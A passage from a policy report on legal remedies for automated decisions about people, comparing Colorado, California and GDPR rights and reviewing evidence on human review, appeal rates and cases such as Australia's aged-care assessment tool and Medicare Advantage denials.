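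She could then ask the institution to correct wrong facts, though not opinions, predictions or scores. She could also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". However, the institution has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that reviewing thousands of them would cost too much. People might therefore be least likely to get a review where software processes the most people.

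The bill's definitions could exclude people this report has already discussed. The bill does not cover activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and an institution might describe a search for undeclared income as fraud prevention. Its employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which may leave out drivers for companies such as Uber. It also defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor running a benefits system better than a public agency, even though the bill lists public benefits among the areas it covers.

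Institutions must keep records for at least three years after a decision. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must normally give an institution 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, if he thinks it can be fixed. The law gives people no new right to sue, but they keep their existing rights, including those under anti-discrimination law. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the Attorney General's department an extra $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but this is still very little for a duty that covers every large employer, lender and insurer in the state.

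Parts of the law still depend on rules that the Colorado General Assembly told the Attorney General to adopt by 1 January 2027, after public comments and at least one hearing. The rules must clarify what the 30-day letter has to contain and how correction and human review will work. They may also give examples of when software "materially influences" a decision.

The bill replaces a broader 2024 law that required institutions to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported that month that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law's start. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*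 adds that a federal executive order against state AI laws has further complicated the position.

### How California differs

On the same date, 1 January 2027, California businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must begin following new regulations from the state's privacy agency. The regulations cover large for-profit businesses and some that trade in personal data, but not public bodies. They apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company with a properly informed reviewer who can change each decision is therefore outside California's rules, but Colorado's may still cover it.

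Unlike Colorado, California gives people a right to opt out before the software decides. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring decisions are also exempt if the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The Californian regulations explicitly cover independent contractors, which Colorado's law does not, so they could help drivers whose accounts an app has blocked.

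The main rights under these laws compare as follows. The GDPR column concerns solely automated decisions.

| Step | GDPR | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Around the time of data collection | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | Before use |
| Reasons | Procedure and principles actually applied | The decision and the software's role | The software's logic and the outcome, on request |
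| Correction | Yes | Facts, but not scores | Yes, under existing privacy law |
| Human reconsideration | Yes, as a safeguard | If commercially reasonable | If the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
| Independent appeal | Regulator or court | No new route | No new route |
| Pause | No general right | No | No |
| Compensation | For damage caused by a breach | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |

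None of them guarantees that the tenant's €600 will continue while she objects. The GDPR comes closest, because a person who disputes the accuracy of data can require an organisation to restrict use of the data while checking it. This might stop the office from using the payroll record again, but would not necessarily restart a payment it had already stopped. She would have to rely on the law governing the subsidy for that.

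### Paying before anyone proves fault

Compensating people without requiring them to prove fault could weaken the incentive to prevent errors. Suppose a national fund paid €1,800 to each of the 1,000 tenants in the earlier example. Neither the office nor the vendor would pay any of it, so neither would save money by taking more precautions.

Car insurance provides some evidence on this point. From the 1970s, some American states restricted lawsuits over car accidents and had injured people claim from their own insurers, whoever had caused the crash. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001) that these systems were associated with more fatal accidents. David Loughran of the research organisation RAND, also in 2001, found no such effect. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes whoever pays, because they could be hurt themselves.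 A housing office has no comparable reason to avoid a wrongful suspension, so the risk may be greater there.

The problem is smaller if the office pays from its own budget, because it saves money whenever it prevents an error. It can recover the vendor's share later. The GDPR already works this way when several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing. Under Article 82, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. An organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

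Colorado's law gives the person harmed less protection. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deploying institution, and neither is liable for the other's share unless existing law already makes it so. Suppose an applicant wins $10,000, and the court finds the vendor 70 per cent at fault and the employer 30 per cent. If each owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, she gets $3,000. Under a rule like Article 82, she could collect the full $10,000 from the employer, which would bear the risk that its vendor could not pay. That seems fairer, because the employer, not the applicant, chose the vendor.

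The Colorado General Assembly did protect incentives in another way. The bill cancels contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for developers whose software was used in ways they had not intended. So a powerful vendor generally cannot use its standard terms to pass the cost of its discriminatory software to employers.

Recovering the money also has to be worth the trouble. An office would not hire a lawyer to recover €1,800 from its vendor for one tenant, but it might do so for 250 tenants and €450,000. Under the €150,000 cap described earlier, the office would bear €300,000 of that even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Public bodies that want to pay tenants promptly therefore have a good reason to refuse such caps when they buy the software.

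More seriously, an office may pay the people who complain without fixing the fault, much as the Australian department did after the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt. If only 100 of the 1,000 wronged tenants claimed, the office would pay €180,000. Better checks would cost €300,000 and halve that bill, saving €90,000, so the office would save money by not improving them.

The office should therefore have to look for other people affected by the same error. Once it knows that the agent matched the tenant to somebody else's payroll record, it can search for every suspension in which the tenant's date of birth differs from the one on the payroll record. If it then had to pay all 1,000 tenants, including those who never objected, the same checks would save it €900,000.

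## Does human review correct the system's errors?

The six views differ partly because their supporters expect different things in practice. Having a human official decide each case protects the tenant only if officials notice the software's mistakes. If wronged people rarely obtain a remedy, making the institution, the vendor or a new legal entity liable does little for her, and the case for putting the remedy first is stronger. Delegation records are worth keeping only if investigators can use them to work out who was responsible. Human review is probably the easiest of these to study, because researchers can give people software with known errors and count how many errors they catch.

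### Two ways a reviewer can be wrong

A caseworker who approves a suspension based on someone else's payroll record has accepted a wrong output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The opposite mistake is to override a correct output, and researchers call a general tendency to do this algorithm aversion.

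Human review reduces errors only if it corrects more than it introduces. Suppose the agent proposes 200 suspensions, and caseworkers catch half of the wrong ones but also overturn a tenth of the right ones. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if at least 34 of the proposed suspensions were wrong.

| | Less accurate agent | More accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions before review | 40 | 10 |
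| Wrong suspensions caught | 20 | 5 |
| Right suspensions overturned | 16 | 19 |
| Errors after review | 36 | 24 |

When caseworkers review the less accurate agent, errors fall from 40 to 36. When the same caseworkers review the more accurate agent, errors rise from 10 to 24, because there are few wrong suspensions to catch and many right ones that they can mistakenly overturn. In general, if E of N outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones and overturn a share f of the right ones, review reduces errors only if dE > f(N − E).

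The two mistakes do different amounts of harm. On the earlier figures, a wrongful suspension does €1,800 of harm, whereas overturning a correct one costs the office €600 a month until somebody notices the error. If that takes one month, the caseworkers checking the better agent prevent €9,000 of harm at a cost of €11,400. An office therefore needs to know both d and f, and it cannot work out either from the number of times its staff overrule the software.

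### Experiments with reviewers

In two studies published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not reliably judge how accurate it was. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software.

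Trained staff might do better than amateurs. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

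| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy on average. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers without a chatbot found easiest. Caseworkers also rejected many right suggestions. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 per cent, although this was far better than the 22 per cent scored by those without one. In the two groups with better chatbots, the chatbot alone would have given more right answers than the caseworkers who used it. This is already a practical concern, because a real chatbot built for caseworkers like these scored 85 per cent on the same questions.

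These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. Gosciak and colleagues also asked them not to look anything up, so caseworkers who could consult the rulebook might catch more of the wrong suggestions.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who do make such decisions. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and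 a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, since they were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Yet they did not follow either AI closely, and even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They often overruled the AI, but not in the cases where doing so would have helped. On average they earned no more than the group without AI, though most would have earned more by always following the advice.

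American participants with much less at stake followed biased advice more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two white and two from another racial group. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose both white candidates about half the time. That share rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the others. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

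The four candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was not an obvious mistake in any single case. A recruiter could defend each choice and still reproduce the AI's discrimination. Finding that discrimination requires comparing the results for many applicants, which a person reviewing one file at a time can't do.

Military training may help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other participants.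 Kahn and colleagues estimate that these rates rise to about 8 and 18 per cent when only the trials with wrong advice are counted.

The difference may not come from training, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates the problem because, judging by the number of trials, the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

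Reviewing an agent's finished work may be harder still, because nothing prompts the reviewer to look at a particular step. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning a fault with no visible sign, such as a payroll record for the wrong person. People who missed a defect were often highly confident that the work was sound. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but people may soon stop checking carefully after things go well.

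Reviewers do not always defer to software. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, likewise finds no sign that they use risk scores as a shortcut. In the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891, providing the scores had no detectable effect on the main outcomes. Judges who pay little attention to a score will not copy its errors, but these findings do not show whether they would notice them.

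### A trial in which people and software did better together

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from a child protection agency in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children who were reported between November 2020 and March 2022 as possibly abused or neglected. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

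Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families overall. A broader index of harm also fell, but the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The algorithm relied mainly on a family's past contact with the agency, while the social workers had also heard the new allegation, so the teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. A child with no history might get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse, and the team could see that it had to investigate.

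The trial compared social workers who had the algorithm with social workers who did not, so it shows that the algorithm helped them. It could not directly test whether the social workers improved on the algorithm, because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated this from the data and concluded that social workers with the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

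A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test, because it caused a similar tool there to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These staff, too, had information about the call that the software lacked.

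By contrast, if the housing caseworker sees only the agent's summary, she can add to its judgement only by opening the original payroll record, reading the tenant's letter or phoning the tenant.

### What reviewers do at work

Staff in ordinary offices may overrule software much less often than participants in experiments do. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz. Finding out whether that was too few would have required profiling a sample of people independently and comparing the results with the software's.

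The ICO's work on recruitment shows more clearly how review fails. Most of the employers it spoke to required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and select people for the next stage by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, software labelled candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject each candidate.

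This is almost the reverse of what the rejected candidates need. A manager who reads the green applications may find someone the software overrated, but an interview would probably reveal that anyway. If the software underrated someone in the red group, nobody will interview that person, so the employer will never learn of the mistake.

The reason is largely the volume of work. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If a proper review took five minutes, one person would need 833 hours, or more than 20 working weeks, to review them all. The ICO found that efficiency and review conflicted most noticeably when employers rejected people.

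Survey results are more reassuring. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance, 84 per cent of British organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, 67 per cent report significant checking, and only 2 per cent report no oversight. These figures cover every use of AI, including many that involve no decision about a person. They are also self-reported, and most of the employers the ICO spoke to had believed that their review was meaningful. In another survey, of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

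The ICO found that some rejections received no proper review. Its findings do not show how many of those rejections were wrong, because it examined procedures rather than what happened to candidates.

### Seventy-two seconds for each case

A caseworker who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. This is four times as long as the caseworker in the invented example had, but far less than the five minutes a proper check takes.

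*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that full review is possible only if VL ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the time needed to review one properly and C is the reviewers' available time. Here VL is 400 × 5 = 2,000 minutes and C is 480 minutes, so the caseworker can properly check 96 cases, or 24 per cent. The office would need more than four people to review all 400.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the cases, or 20, are wrong. Proper checks that catch 90 per cent of these errors would find 18, while hurried checks that catch only 20 per cent would find four and miss 16. A manager who relies on reports from the hurried reviewers would put the software's error rate at 1 per cent instead of 5. Because worse review makes the software look more accurate, the manager may decide that the caseworker can handle even more cases.

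*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of reviewers with a backlog, shows why they check fewer outputs when they are busy, and notes that busy periods often bring more difficult cases. An economic downturn, for example, could bring a benefits office more claims and harder ones, because more claimants would have recently changed jobs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers may tire of approving requests and eventually lose the skills they need. This can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious error gets through.

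### Which conditions improve review?

Giving reviewers fewer cases is the most obvious improvement, and the arithmetic above shows that it is sometimes necessary. The experimental support is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task, although this may be because more careful people work more slowly. A housing office could test the effect of caseload by giving some caseworkers 100 cases a day and others 400, with the same known errors in each batch.

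The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers information the software lacks. It comes from real decisions about children in two American counties, and it is easy to see why the extra information helps. But neither study varied the information at random. The Colorado teams also discussed each case together, and Grimon and Mills think this may have contributed to their success, so a lone caseworker might not do as well with the same information.

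In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested asking people to decide before they saw the software's answer, along with similar ways of making them think first. These methods reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply showing them an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Everyone in the study by Kahn and colleagues also decided first, and fairly few followed wrong advice, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Deciding first takes more time because the caseworker has to examine the whole file, so it may be practical only for suspensions and other serious decisions.

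Reviewers need authority to overrule the software, but that authority is not enough to ensure that they correct its errors. The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues could overrule the AI and often did so with no benefit. In follow-up interviews, some asked for better guidance on when to override it and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. An official who can overrule the software but expects her manager to object may do much the same.

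*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree with the software as well as when they disagree, and that somebody audit a sample of the approvals. If caseworkers have to give reasons only when they overrule the agent, agreeing is less work, which encourages automation bias. The audit is the more valuable measure, because a busy caseworker can paste the same reason into every file, but a second person who opens the payroll record can see whether the first one missed something.

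### Laws that depend on a human's presence

Under the EU and British rules, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply when a person meaningfully reviews the decision. But the ICO's draft test for meaningful review covers how a reviewer works, not how many errors she catches. In Gaudeul's experiment, professionals had full authority and could see how the AI had weighed each characteristic, yet the AI's discrimination still affected their choices. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research team, concluded from that experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Wilson and colleagues argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules calling for a human in the loop are inadequate for the same reason.

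A regulator could also ask for evidence of results. Over several months, the housing office could add 50 invented tenants with wrong payroll matches to the caseworkers' files, along with some correct matches. If caseworkers caught 45 of the 50 and rarely overturned a correct match, the office could reasonably claim that its review was meaningful. If they caught 15, it should have to treat the suspensions as automated, whatever its written procedure said. Airports already test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. The test cases might also keep caseworkers alert, if the brief effect of visible failures in *Looks Fine to Me* holds up in larger studies.

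Green proposed something similar in 2022. Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to show that it was suitable for the decision and that any human oversight they relied on worked. The burden of proof would fall on the institution, which can run such tests, rather than on the tenant, who sees only her own case.

Colorado's law depends less on the quality of review, because it still applies when an employee makes the final decision. That approach seems safer, given how often reviewers in these studies missed errors, but the law helps only people who manage to use the rights it gives them.

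## Do people who are wronged obtain a remedy?

A right to a review helps only the people who ask for one, and only if the reviewer can correct the decision. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, the aged-care software mentioned earlier, is a useful test of both conditions. Assessors cannot override its results, and several published counts show what happened to the people who objected.

### How the tool sets a person's funding

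Australia's Support at Home program, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing and help with showering so that older people can stay in their own homes. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters information about their health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then uses this information to assign a funding classification. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning that its rules were written by people rather than learned from data.

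The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for ongoing services, each with its own quarterly budget. These budgets ranged from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year when the programme began. A separate algorithm determines how urgent each case is. According to the department's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025), people receive funding as it becomes available, based on their approval date and whether their priority is urgent, high, medium or standard.

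The tool can therefore give someone too little money or make them wait too long for it. SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) reports on a man with a low priority whose funding came three weeks after he died.

The department's early guidance promised assessors the power to override the result. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support*. Senator Paul Scarr pointed out in March 2026 that the ban on overriding appeared in a user guide for assessors and not in the Aged Care Rules (*Senate Speech*). A department can change a user guide more easily than a rule, but changing the guide might not be enough to restore the power, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman later found that the law gave assessors no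 authority to substitute their own decision.

An assessor who thinks a result is badly wrong can still change the answers they entered, and could be tempted to do so until the classification looks right. This would help the person being assessed but make the data useless for checking the algorithm.

Nobody knows how often the results are wrong. According to an analysis in Aged Care Insite, the assessment combines 11 separate validated tools, each with its own error rate, and these errors compound. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. The other 43 per cent would not necessarily get the wrong budget, because a small error in one tool may leave the classification unchanged. A more serious problem identified in the analysis is that no study has tested how well the assessments predict the services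 people go on to need.

### What happened to requests for review

Under the old assessment system, 170 people asked for a review in all of 2024–25. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests in roughly the first seven months of the new tool, so the monthly rate rose more than ninefold. Publicity around the tool, or a new programme with new charges, may explain some of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

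| Date in 2026 | Requests since November 2025 | Finalised | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 678 | Not stated | 5 |
| April | About 800 | 181 | 24 |
| Early June | 989 | 606 | 132 |

The February figures come from an opposition party, the Nationals. Their *Labor's scandalous aged care failings called out* contrasts 5 successes in 678 requests with a success rate of 36 per cent before November. This comparison is unfair because the 678 include undecided requests, while the 36 per cent refers to reviews. The April figures, which The Medical Republic reported from the Senate hearing, allow a better comparison, with 13 per cent of finalised requests leading to a change. By June the share had risen to 22 per cent, still below 36 per cent, although the older figure may leave out withdrawn requests.

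The June count also leaves 65 of the 606 finalised requests unexplained. Liao reports that the department affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, recorded 215 requests as withdrawn and found that 102 had no legal standing, which adds up to 541. The total of 989 requests also appears in a 16 June article by HelloCare (2026), an Australian aged-care news site, so the count dates from mid-June or earlier, when several hundred requests were still open.

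The success rate depends on which requests are counted. The department changed 132 decisions, which is 13 per cent of all requests, 22 per cent of finalised requests and 59 per cent of the 224 cases in which it is known to have either affirmed or changed the decision. If the 65 missing cases were also either affirmed or changed, the last figure could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent.

The 215 people who withdrew account for more than a third of the finalised requests, so the withdrawals matter as much as the successes. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them what they needed. Others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. Without knowing the reasons, nobody can tell whether the review system worked for them.

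### The case for consistency

The government has a reasonable argument for not letting assessors override the tool. Many organisations carry out the assessments, under contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, and some assessors will be more generous than others. If they could override the result, two people with the same needs might receive different budgets. Funding is also limited, so a more generous budget for one person can mean a longer wait for another. In the experiments on human review described earlier, people often overruled correct outputs, which gives the government's argument some support.

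But the tool guarantees only that people with the same recorded answers get the same result. Two women may both need help with showering, but their needs differ if one has a daughter who is about to move abroad. If the form has no place for this, the tool will treat them alike. Reviews also bring back some of the inconsistency that the government wanted to remove. If two people have identical answers and only one asks for a review, that person may end up with a larger budget. The difference then depends on who objected, which seems a worse basis for funding than an assessor's judgement.

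The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that consistency was the aim, but considers that many features of the programme also ration access and limit spending. If so, an override would cost the government money, which would help explain its reluctance.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman published his investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box". He also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on explaining, reviewing and auditing automated decisions, including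 one to make the algorithms public.

The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether it was detailed enough for independent experts to work out people's results. That is a good test of transparency for a rules-based tool, because a family that can reproduce a classification from the recorded answers can also see which answer made the difference.

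The department defended the algorithm by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that the department's secretary had already confirmed that nobody trialled the final algorithm before the launch. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so his report is strong evidence of poor administration but not of a high error rate.

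His main recommendation was a law allowing decision-makers to override the tool's result if it was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. The minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight.

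The government has so far made narrower changes. In June it announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can worsen quickly and whose urgent needs the tool had repeatedly missed. Since 29 June, cases with clear input errors have been able to go back to the assessor, and the department later added an escalation route for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

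Whether these changes are enough depends on where the errors come from. The department has blamed assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Sending cases back to assessors is the right remedy if they are entering wrong answers, but if the answers are accurate and the rule gives them too little weight, reassessment will produce the same result.

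A route for exceptional circumstances would also miss many ordinary mistakes. When the programme began, the difference between the fourth and fifth classifications was about A$10,000 a year. Someone placed one level too low could lose several hours of help a week, but her case would not be exceptional, especially if the same rule had affected thousands of others.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

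In March 2026 Rae said that the tool was "doing a good job" because there had been 800 complaints from 180,000 assessments, a rate of less than half a per cent. This assumes that everyone who did not complain received the right result. Critics of automated systems often make the opposite mistake, treating the share of appeals that succeed as the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Only 200 people appeal, and 120 of them win, all rightly.

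| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |
| Overturn rate | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Error rate | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Share of wronged people put right | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |

Of the people who were wrongly refused, 12 per cent obtained a remedy. This is the figure that matters most to them, but nobody can calculate it from the agency's appeal statistics, because those do not include the 880 people who were wrongly refused and obtained no remedy. It would be misleading for the agency to say that 98 per cent of people accepted its decisions, or for a critic to say that the agency was wrong 60 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent is the share of appeals that succeeded, which is much higher than the error rate because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

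If the appeal body always decides correctly, at least 120 refusals were wrong and at least 80 were right. The statistics are therefore consistent with any error rate between 1.2 and 99.2 per cent.

The overturn rate can fall even as more wronged people obtain a remedy. If the agency explained its decisions better and offered help with appeals, 2,000 people might appeal, including 900 of the 1,000 it had wronged. If 810 of those 900 won, the overturn rate would fall from 60 to about 41 per cent, while the share of wronged people put right would rise from 12 to 81 per cent. A minister who judged the agency by its overturn rate would see an improvement, but for the wrong reason, and one who judged it by the number of appeals would think it had got much worse.

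To measure the error rate, someone has to decide a random sample of cases again, including cases that nobody appealed. For the Integrated Assessment Tool, experienced clinicians could reassess 400 people without seeing the algorithm's result. If they disagreed with it in 10 per cent of cases, the true disagreement rate would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent. At two hours per person, this would take 800 hours, which is a small effort for a programme of this size. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so two of them should assess at least some of the same people.

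### Medicare Advantage

Figures from American health insurance show both how often people appeal and how often they succeed. Older and disabled people can choose private Medicare Advantage plans instead of the government's own Medicare insurance, and the insurers require advance approval for many treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. About 9 per cent of all denials were therefore at least partly reversed.

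The inspector general of the US health department measured errors directly in a 2022 report. Reviewers, including doctors, examined a random sample of 250 denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019, and found that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below an overturn rate of about 80 per cent, but 13 per cent of 4.1 million denials would still be more than 500,000 wrong denials a year.

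The 9 per cent and 13 per cent figures do not show that most wronged patients obtained a remedy. The figures come from different years, and an appeal often succeeds because a doctor sends in a missing document. In such cases the original denial may have been correct on the file the insurer had, and so not an error. Some of the reversals therefore went to patients outside the 13 per cent, and an unknown number of patients within it never appealed.

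These totals cover denials by people as well as software. A class action against UnitedHealth, the largest of the insurers, concerns software more directly. The plaintiffs, who include the families of deceased patients, allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing-home care. They claim an error rate of 90 per cent because more than nine in ten appeals against such denials succeeded, but they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. By those figures, fewer than 2 in 1,000 denials were overturned, and about 998 were never appealed, so it is unknown how many of those were wrong. UnitedHealth says that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed and dismissed most of the others.

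The low appeal rate is a better argument for the plaintiffs than the overturn rate. If patients who appeal win so often, it is strange that so few do. An insurer that knows few patients will appeal can save money by refusing claims first and paying only those who object.

Medicare Advantage has one rule that other systems could copy. If an insurer upholds its own denial of care on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to file a second appeal to reach that reviewer.

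### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan is one of the few places where the state reviewed every case. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that looked for fraud by comparing benefit claims with employers' records. In some cases the software spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, much as Robodebt did. When the records did not match, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when they found work. If they did not answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. They then owed the benefits and a penalty of up to four times as much, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

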